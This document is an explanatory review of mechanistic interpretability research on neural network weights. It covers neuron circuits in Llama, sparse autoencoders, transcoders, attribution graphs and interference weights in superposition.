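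Newgas estimates that the dense arrangement is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are present. Each neuron is noisier in the dense arrangement, but each output can average over many more neurons. Training also penalized large weights, which favours spreading a computation out. Even when there were enough neurons to give every pair its own, training still produced the dense arrangement. If the same happens in large models, a search for a few important connections would miss much of the computation. Whether it does is uncertain, because the networks had clean inputs and a very large readout layer, and Newgas does not expect such tidy two-valued weights outside toy models.

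Being able to read an AND from a pattern of neurons also does not show that training put it there. Hänni and colleagues proved that ANDs can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. Newgas confirmed this in practice by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout, which developed a similar pattern.

### Recovering a formula from the weights alone

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh looked for such patterns in the weights of trained networks. One network, with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output, learned to answer "true" when both inputs in at least one of eight specific pairs were present.

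The matrix of weights from inputs to neurons looks random until the columns of paired inputs are placed side by side and only the neurons with positive weights to the output are kept. The two columns of each pair are then almost identical, and their positive weights mark the neurons in the pair's code. For inputs 3 and 11, for instance, the code consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

Neuron 4 belongs to four of these codes, so it responds much the same to inputs 3 and 11, which are a pair, as to inputs 3 and 4, which are not. The whole set of neurons distinguishes these cases because inputs 3 and 11 share six code neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only two. Another neuron, with a negative weight to the output, offsets most of the signal from those two neurons.

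Without using the formula, a simple program recovered nearly every pair in networks that had learned their task well. It ignored the signs of the weights and matched each column to the one it correlated with best. In such a network, a positive weight from input 3 to neuron 4 means that neuron 4 belongs to the code for input 3. The weight reflects how the network stores input 3 and does not link one concept to another.

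Unlike Newgas's networks, this one had only eight pairs to detect, which may be why it formed separate codes. It had enough neurons to give each pair its own, but the codes overlapped anyway. The paper suggests that training is more likely to reach an overlapping solution because there are more of them.

The program depends on knowing what each input stands for and that the formula is made of pairs. The inputs to a middle layer of a language model have no such labels. The paper's work on deeper networks is preliminary.

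### Small circuits in a language model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case so far that the neurons of large language models are useful units of analysis. Few researchers expected them to be. Most of the paper's experiments use Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which contains 14,336 neurons.

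Arora and colleagues' main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the preference should reverse if the secretary is singular. They used four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for choosing neurons and 40 more for testing. They estimated each neuron's effect on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, kept the neurons with the largest effects as the circuit, and held all the others at their average activations. If the circuit is good, the gap remains, and it disappears when the circuit's own neurons are held at their averages instead.

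A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each word position where it matters, passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave broadly similar results.

Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, researchers measured the MLP's output, where a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. That alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. Second, they estimated effects with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, and needs only one gradient.

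They also traced how a version of Llama trained to follow instructions answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After they removed 12 neurons that were active on every task, their method selected 257. They read automatic descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 with clear meanings, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

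These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. But the 23 were selected for readability, so we can infer little about the other 234 from their clear labels. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups neurons and describes the groups automatically. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to read the descriptions and do the grouping. The model found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

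### Few neurons, but connections that change

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among their 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 per cent of the gap between the verb forms.

These connections are not fixed weights either. The strength of a connection is the source neuron's activation times the gradient of the target neuron in the linear version of the model, and both depend on the input. Part of the reason is that a neuron in Llama has two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the vector that the layer reads, the neuron outputs

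s × (g·x) × (u·x)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with g·x. Suppose an earlier neuron adds a direction o to x for each unit of its activation. Leaving aside attention and the rescaling between layers, the connection per unit is

(s/2) × [(u·x)(g·o) + (g·x)(u·o)]

RelP includes the factor of one half so that it does not count the product twice. The weights fix g·o and u·o, but x determines how much each contributes to the connection. If g·o is 1 and u·o is −1, an input with g·x = 1 and u·x = 3 gives an s of 0.73 and a connection of +0.73. An input with g·x = 3 and u·x = 1 gives an s of 0.95 and a connection of −0.95. The same weights make the earlier neuron excite the later one on the first input and inhibit it on the second.

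The neurons in these circuits can have other meanings outside the task. Llama's neurons can be negative as well as positive, and the two signs often go with different concepts. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 11158 in layer 30 has the largest effect at the word just before the verb. It is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron from the same circuit is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative for plural forms in other languages, including German and Ukrainian.

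On English test sentences, a weight leading out of neuron 11158 may fairly be described as helping the verb agree with its subject. In Russian text, the same weight carries a signal about Russian words. The agreement test cannot detect this role because it uses only English sentences and measures only whether the verb scores are preserved.

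## Connections between extracted features

A separate unit for each concept would avoid mixed signals like those from Llama's neuron 11158. The main alternative to reading neurons is therefore to extract features first and then work out how strongly one feature drives another. Researchers who do this study the combined effect of all the weights between two features rather than the meaning of a single weight, usually with the help of a second network that imitates part of the first.

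### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a large sample of a layer's activations. It takes a vector of activations x and computes

s = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Ds + c

Each number in s is the strength of one feature. Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix E, used to compute its strength from the activations, and a column in the decoder matrix D, which is its direction. Training pushes x̂ towards x, while a penalty on the sum of the strengths pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues used 64 times as many for one language model in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Training finds the features without a preset list of concepts. A person or a language model then labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

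The formula rᵀWd gives every connection between two such dictionaries when a single matrix W lies between them. It isn't enough across an MLP layer, because thousands of neurons lie between the input and the output, each with its own nonlinear function, and a typical feature involves very many of them.

The strength of a connection between two features can depend on which other features are active. Suppose the input dictionary has a feature for surnames and one for opening brackets, and the layer computes an output feature for citations as ReLU(surname + bracket − 1). Raising the surname feature from 0 to 1 raises the citation feature from 0 to 1 if the text has an opening bracket, but leaves it at 0 otherwise. The connection therefore has a strength of 1 in texts with a bracket and 0 in texts without one. An average over many texts would fall between the two and describe neither case.

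Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give a similar example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. If a researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature on one input, the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. Others had suggested such a substitute, but they were the ones who developed it into a way of tracing circuits. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, except that training compares its output with the MLP's output instead of with x. The training loss is

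‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (the sum of the feature strengths)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

In the example, a transcoder could have a citation feature that takes input from the surname and bracket features with a weight of 1 each and has a bias of −1. The ReLU now comes at the end of the connection instead of in the middle. The surname feature therefore adds its strength times 1 to the citation feature's input in every text, and only whether the citation feature fires depends on what else is present.

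The same holds between transcoders in different layers. An earlier feature with strength z adds z times its decoder vector d to the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream with its encoder vector e. The earlier feature therefore contributes

z × (d · e)

to the later feature's input. The strength z changes with the text, while d · e is fixed once training ends. This is the formula rᵀWd again, with e as the read-off direction and the identity matrix as W, because the residual stream carries d forward unchanged.

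This product doesn't include the MLP's own weights, which affect it only through the input and output examples the transcoder learned from. A connection between two transcoder features therefore describes the transcoder, and it applies to the original model only as far as the two work in the same way.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, inserting a transcoder harmed a model's predictions no more than inserting a sparse autoencoder. They also examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

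To test whether the connections themselves were readable, researchers tried to work out what a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small meant without seeing any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to features in the first layer, whose meaning they could find by multiplying each token's embedding by the feature's encoder. These inputs corresponded to a semicolon at the current position and, before it, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. The surname feature had strong fixed connections from a feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones, which a test on one input could not establish. The researchers guessed that the ninth-layer feature fires on semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

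### Virtual weights across layers

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so a single feature can replace the whole chain. In the Copenhagen example, the average input-to-output path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model called 18L, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

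The virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t is

V = (the sum of s's decoders for the layers from s up to the one before t) · (t's encoder)

Suppose s is in layer 2 and t is in layer 5. Feature t reads the residual stream after the MLPs of layers 2, 3 and 4 have written to it, so the virtual weight is the sum of the products of s's decoders for those three layers with t's encoder. If the products are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the virtual weight is 0.7, and an activation of 2 in s adds 1.4 to t's input. The decoders for layer 5 and beyond don't affect t because they write to the stream after t reads it.

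A source feature can also affect its target through attention. An attention head copies part of the source's output to another word position, where the target reads it. The head's matrices are fixed, but the share of attention it gives to each word varies with the input. If the matrices alone give a connection of 0.4, the path has a strength of 0.36 when the attention is 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.1. Finally, the source may act indirectly by activating other features that drive the target, and this depends on whether those features fire. Only the direct path through the residual stream has the same strength for every input (leaving aside the rescaling before each layer), and it can connect only features at the same word position.

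Ameisen and colleagues found most virtual weights hard to understand, partly because they leave out attention and partly because of interference weights, which are strong but serve no function. For a feature that makes 18L name a game, many of the strongest connections came from features with no clear link to games.

Raw virtual weights still contain some useful information. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on image models and, for each of 50 classes of photograph, disabled the ten concepts with the largest virtual weights in that class's circuit. The accuracy of CLIP, one of the models, fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Disabling random concepts raised it to 0.66, so differences of a few points mean little here, but disabling the top ten also lowered accuracy by about a tenth in the two other models. Weighting each connection by how often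 both its concepts are active identified more important concepts, and disabling those lowered CLIP's accuracy to 0.22.

### Attribution graphs

Because fixed connections are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record each head's attention pattern, and hold those patterns constant. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. The resulting model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt, and every direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

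The strength of a connection here is the source's activation times its weight to the target, which includes the paths through attention. A feature's input is the sum of all the connections into it. An attribution graph is the network of these connections between features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The usual pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. A person then groups features that play similar roles.

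For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and one for numbers ending in 9 drive a "6+9" feature, which drives features for sums ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the sign of chosen features in the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as in 9+9=18. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6+6=12, but the model answered 91. The experiments are better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of what happens when one of them is disrupted.

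An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. It can show that the "6+9" feature helped produce 95 on this prompt, but each connection in it includes activations and attention patterns specific to this prompt.

### Ten thousand sums

To find out whether the same circuit is used for other sums, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. In 18L, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Most of the connections now made sense. For example, features for "6+9" and "7+8" both feed features that make the model output a number ending in 5. This reading is global because the weights don't depend on any single prompt.

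The intermediate "6+9" features are there because a single feature can't detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. To detect sums equal to 5, it would have to fire for both 1+4 and 2+3. But the combined inputs for those two problems have the same total as the combined inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also fire for at least one of these, and neither equals 5. With a layer of features for particular combinations, a later feature can add up only the combinations that equal 5.

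Restricting the domain helped partly by removing connections unrelated to addition. A dictionary of 10 million features, the largest for 18L, has about 50 trillion pairs, while 2,931 features have about 4 million. Many pairs in the full dictionary may never be active together, and the virtual weight between two such features has no effect, however large it is.

Features are also much clearer on addition problems, because a 100 by 100 grid, with one square for each pair of numbers, shows everything a feature does on this task. Outside arithmetic, researchers have to infer a feature's meaning from sample texts, and Ameisen and colleagues made several mistakes when they tried this with the addition features. For example, they mistook a "6+9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the texts. With that label, its virtual weight would have looked like a connection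 between two copies of the same concept.

Addition also suits virtual weights better than most tasks do, because attention brings both numbers to the equals sign, where direct paths can perform much of the remaining computation. The labels apply only to addition, since the selection doesn't account for anything else these features do in ordinary text.

### What transcoders leave out

Transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. The largest one for 18L had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the error was 21.7 per cent, with 235 active features. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of 18L's MLPs at once without correcting the errors, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*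 (2026) reports a similar problem in an image model. The model performed almost normally with only its late layers replaced, but got worse when the replacement covered all layers and all parts of the image.

In an attribution graph, the errors appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. They can hide the whole explanation of a behavior. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

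Dictionaries can also divide a concept too finely, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. The connection from some concept to "say 'during'" therefore consists of many virtual weights, spread over features for different contexts. Researchers can group these features by hand, but the right grouping may differ from prompt to prompt.

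Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others, because the method keeps attention patterns fixed. For example, the model correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it leaves out the step that selects the right year, in which the model attends to those tokens rather than to 1776 or 1865.

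### The same output by a different method

Even a transcoder with no errors on its training data could work differently from the original layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on varied, sparse lists learns the same solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that fires on that list and outputs all three 1s together.

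The output is correct, and using the new feature gives a lower sparsity penalty because it replaces three features. But its weights connect the first input to the second and third outputs. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, so these connections exist only in the substitute.

Olah's suggested remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalizing differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer removed the memorized feature, but some remaining features were still slightly off. Olah calls the results very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

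Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a network's calculation, because a feature can write to layers far ahead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit, where the transcoder can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. For instance, a network might check in one layer whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, then combine the two results in the next layer. Features in the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder can write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The virtual weights then connect the inputs to the answer without the step in between.

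The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is lower for such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoders. Four decoders of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so one feature that writes to four layers adds less to the penalty than four equally active features that write to one layer each. The shorter paths in the Copenhagen example may have the same drawback. Ameisen and colleagues point out that Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other in the original model, which the cross-layer graph would not show.

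Experiments on the original model can show how serious these differences are. Ameisen and colleagues removed features, compared the effects on later features with the attribution graphs' predictions, and found a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the version with transcoders. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A connection between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain of connections.

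The strongest recent evidence against transcoders comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 publicly available single-layer transcoders. Many of the features were near copies of individual neurons, with almost the same input and output weights. These copies typically made up about half of all feature activity in late layers. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

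The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. If a feature disappears when training is repeated, its virtual weights disappear too, and it is hard to argue that they describe the original model.

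Transcoders may still help where neurons are truly polysemantic. When given the Russian word for "red" to translate, Gemma used three polysemantic neurons in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. The transcoder had clean features for red, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far such features reflect the model's own representation. Their Jacobian test also covers only small changes to the input.

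### Keeping the original layer

Farnik and colleagues train one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and keep the real MLP between them instead of replacing it. The Jacobian from input features to output features gives the strength of each connection. With ordinary autoencoders, most active input features affect most active output features, so they add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries, which pushes both autoencoders toward features with few strong connections.

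The full Jacobian would have around a billion entries for a single token, far too many to compute. But their autoencoders allow only 32 features to be active at once on each side, which leaves 1,024 entries. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. In the Pythia models they studied, the pair had far fewer large connections than ordinary autoencoders, with little loss of accuracy, and its features were about as interpretable. The connections were much less sparse in models with random weights, so the sparsity seems to reflect something the models learned.

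A Jacobian describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a large one. They subtracted 1 from the strength of an input feature, which was typically 2.5, and for 97.7 per cent of pairs the output feature changed by almost exactly the predicted amount. The test changes only one feature, so it doesn't establish that a connection is the same for every input. In the citation example, the surname's effect is linear between 0 and 1 in any given text, but the slope is 1 if the text has a bracket and 0 if it doesn't. The method also handles only one layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues designed it for an older type of MLP than most current models use.

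Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the model instead. A neuron in a bilinear layer is like one in Llama without the factor s, and computes just

(w · x) × (v · x)

If x is a sum of features with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of features. The strength of an output feature, before its own ReLU, is therefore

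the sum, over all pairs i and j, of Bᵢⱼ × fᵢ × fⱼ

where the numbers Bᵢⱼ follow exactly from the layer's weights and the feature directions. Each connection runs from a pair of input features to one output feature, and it is the same for every input. The effect of one feature alone still depends on the others, but the table of numbers says exactly how.

Pearce and colleagues found a clear example in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature fires on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its largest entries pair a feature for negation with features that promote negative words, and neither kind has much effect without the other. Two input directions account for much of this. One raises the output by the square of its activation, and the other lowers it in the same way. A feature for negative words alone activates both directions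 about equally, so their effects cancel, but adding a negation strengthens the first. This works much like the identity that rewrites xy as a difference of two squares. The value calculated from these two directions alone correlates with the output feature's activation at 0.66, and at 0.76 when activations are large.

Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, but across three models, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from two directions. The analysis requires a model with bilinear layers, which perform slightly worse than the gated layers in most current models. It also needs a dictionary of features. In the language models, both the input and output features came from sparse autoencoders, so the table of connections is exact only for the features those autoencoders found.

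## Interference weights: strong connections that serve no function

Even with a perfect dictionary, some connections between features would be meaningless. Features that share dimensions also share weights, which can create strong connections between unrelated features. These are the interference weights that Ameisen and colleagues encountered.

### Why some unwanted connections are unavoidable

Suppose a network has to pass n features through a space of m dimensions, such as the residual stream, and recover each one unchanged on the other side. The ideal table of connections has a 1 from each feature to itself and a 0 everywhere else, which is the n-by-n identity matrix. The table the network actually has is

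U = RD

where the columns of D are the feature directions and the rows of R are the read-off directions. Every row of U is a weighted combination of the m rows of D, so U has at most m independent rows. In other words, its rank is at most m. The identity matrix has rank n. If n is greater than m, U therefore cannot be the identity, whatever directions the network uses.

The example with cats and cars escaped this problem only because it had no more concepts than neurons.

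There is also a minimum size for the unwanted connections. If each feature connects to itself with strength 1, the diagonal of U adds up to n. For a matrix of rank m, the square of that total is at most m times the sum of all the squared entries. The squares of the unwanted connections must therefore add up to at least

n²/m − n

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 500 − 100 = 400, spread over 9,900 unwanted connections. Their squared strengths average about 0.04, so a typical connection has a strength of about 0.2, positive or negative.

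### Three features in a plane, then five

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and each feature's read-off is its own direction, the table of connections is

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only feature 1 is present, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the output is correct. Elhage and colleagues conclude that negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present at a time. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear in the output at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the output is zero. This combination is the rarest when features are sparse, so it is the best one to get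 wrong.

Five features in a plane form a pentagon. Each feature has a connection of 0.309 to each of its two neighbours and −0.809 to each of the other two. The ReLU no longer removes all the interference from a single feature, because some of it is positive. A negative bias can remove the rest if the network also strengthens its connections to make up for the bias. Multiplying every connection by 1.447 and using a bias of −0.447 reproduces any one feature exactly when it is active alone at full strength. The table shows the outputs after the ReLU, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon.

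| Features present | Bias | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | none | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | none | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.447 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.447 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output omits both features that are present and includes one that isn't. The bias also hides weak features, since a feature at strength 0.3 now produces no output. Yet these errors may be worth accepting. If each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of inputs, about 20 per cent of inputs contain exactly one of the five and only about 2 per cent contain more.

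All the directions in these examples are known exactly, so a poor dictionary is not the cause of the unwanted connections. Someone who read the pentagon's connections as the network's knowledge would conclude that feature 1 is strong evidence against feature 3, although nothing in the task supports this.

### Weight superposition

In a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah considered two layers that both hold features in superposition, and imagined the ideal weights that would connect those features if each had its own dimension. When the layers are compressed into fewer dimensions, each ideal weight becomes a pattern spread over the whole weight matrix. The pattern is the outer product of the target feature's direction and the source feature's direction, multiplied by the ideal weight. The real matrix is roughly the sum of these patterns. Olah called this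 weight superposition.

The weight patterns that store two connections interfere in proportion to the overlap between their source features times the overlap between their target features. Suppose a network needs a connection of 1 from "Paris" to "France". By chance, the direction for "Paris" overlaps with that for "violin" by 0.3, and the direction for "France" overlaps with that for "rain" by 0.2. Storing the useful connection then creates three more: 0.3 from "violin" to "France", 0.2 from "Paris" to "rain", and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from "violin" to "rain". In a layer with thousands of useful connections, these side effects add up, and some of the totals may be large.

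The overlap can also help. If "Lyon" rather than "violin" overlaps with "Paris", the overlap supplies part of the connection that "Lyon" needs to "France". Olah noted that interference between weights seemed able to help in this way, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. Prieto and colleagues' later result with "December" and "Christmas" suggests that interference between features can help too.

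### Two definitions of an interference weight

To study the unwanted connections, one needs a network in which the right connections are known. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found one in the earlier toy models of superposition, which compress a list of features x and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Researchers had mostly used this network to study how features fit into a small space. Olah and his co-authors treat it as a set of very simple circuits, each of which copies one feature from input to output. WᵀW is then a table of the connections between features, and ideally it would be the identity matrix. They present their results as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting.

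Interference weights can be defined in two main ways. The first compares the network with an ideal one that has no superposition, and the interference weight is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. The second uses ablation, which means setting one connection to zero and measuring the change in the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce. The connection is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

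The two definitions can disagree in the pentagon, where the connection from feature 1 to feature 3 is −0.809. The ideal value is zero, so by the first definition the whole connection is interference. By the second, whether it is interference depends on which features appear together. With no bias and every present feature at full strength, the connection does harm when 1 and 3 are both present, because it cuts the output for feature 3 from 1 to 0.19, a squared error of 0.65. When 1 and 2 are present without 3, the connection helps, because it cancels the 0.309 that feature 2 adds to feature 3 and so avoids a squared error of 0.10. The same happens when 1 and 4 are present without 3.

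If all these pairs are equally common, the harm outweighs the benefit, and the connection is interference under both definitions. If 1 and 3 never appear together, only the benefit is left, and the connection is real under the second definition. Training may well produce such cases, since Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to interfere, especially negatively.

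The connection from feature 1 is useful here only because the connections from features 2 and 4 to feature 3 are unwanted. Removing all three together would do no harm. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes this general criticism of the second definition, which tests one weight at a time and can miss how weights interact.

The definitions can also give different results for useful connections. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, while the whole connection is real under the second. A compressed network may also leave out a weak connection that the ideal network would have. The resulting weight of zero then includes interference under the first definition, even though there is nothing to ablate.

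The first definition matches what the network would do if it had more room, but applying it requires the ideal weights, which nobody has for a real model. The second requires only the network, its features and some data. Both take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large dictionary, so researchers have looked for estimates that need less.

### Two training runs

Olah and colleagues trained their network on 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2 per cent of the time. Only 100 of its 10,000 connections are wanted, those from each feature to itself. They then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the training examples, and plotted each connection's strength in one network against its strength in the other.

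The real connections were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were independent, so a weight's strength in the first network gave no information about its strength in the second. One would expect this if the task determines the real connections and chance determines which features end up close together.

Olah and colleagues stopped training these networks early because the results looked more like those from a language model. With further training, the real connections came to match perfectly between runs. The interference weights became more regular but still differed.

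The resemblance to a language model was the reason for the experiment. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team had trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and extracted features from each with sparse autoencoders. In a one-layer model, each feature has a nearly linear effect on the score of every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate these effects by multiplying the matrices. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the effects on most tokens clustered around zero, while the effects on Hebrew characters and pieces of them formed a much smaller, separate group on the positive side. Olah and colleagues' toy network produced a similar pattern.

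Comparing the two language models gave the same impression. A feature that responds to Arabic script had strong connections to Arabic tokens in both models, but its connections to all other tokens were only weakly related between the models. Josh Batson, who first made these comparisons, suggested that the unrelated part might be interference.

### When size does not separate them

Researchers cannot simply ignore all small weights, because not every feature is like the Hebrew one. The 2023 study also found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of random-looking letters and digits. Its connections also included a second group, to tokens typical of base64, but this group overlapped with the main one and the change from one to the other was gradual. Almost any short run of letters can occur in base64, and many are also common elsewhere. The token "fr", for example,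 also stands for French, so a useful connection to it should raise its score only slightly. Such weak but useful connections were the same size as the interference.

The copying task cannot reproduce this, because all its real connections have an ideal strength of 1. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, in which the correct output is

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here A is a table of ideal connections between 128 input features and 128 output features, and v is a constant of −0.1. The features form eight groups of 16, with no connections between groups. Within a group, each connection exists with a probability of 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1, so about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. The network has to approximate them through only 16 dimensions, using one matrix to compress the inputs and another to produce the outputs. Each input feature is present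 30 per cent of the time.

In this model, real connections and interference weights overlap in size, as they do for base64. But with other settings, the two runs often produced the same arrangement of features, or arrangements too different for a comparison to be informative. When Olah and colleagues trained the networks to convergence, they could not find settings that kept both the overlap and the differences between runs.

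Arora and colleagues also had trouble reproducing it. After trying a range of settings, they got reliable results only by fixing the matrix that compresses the inputs and training the rest. Fixing the matrix prevents the network from learning convenient input directions, so it may cause more interference than ordinary training would. Their replication nevertheless gave direct evidence that interference weights do harm. They ranked the connections by importance and removed the least important first. With the right number removed, the network made smaller errors than with all its connections intact.

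### Noise, or part of the network?

That result supports the simplest argument for ignoring interference weights. Training favours weights that reduce the loss. Interference weights don't reduce it, but the network could not get the useful connections without them. The connection from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer transformer described earlier, for example, serves no purpose.

Olah and colleagues add that interference weights should disappear if one expands the network so that every connection has its own weight, and then continues training. But they note that features are rarely perfectly monosemantic, so the loss may slightly favour some interference weights. The larger network might also use its extra room to mix in new features or learn connections the original never had.

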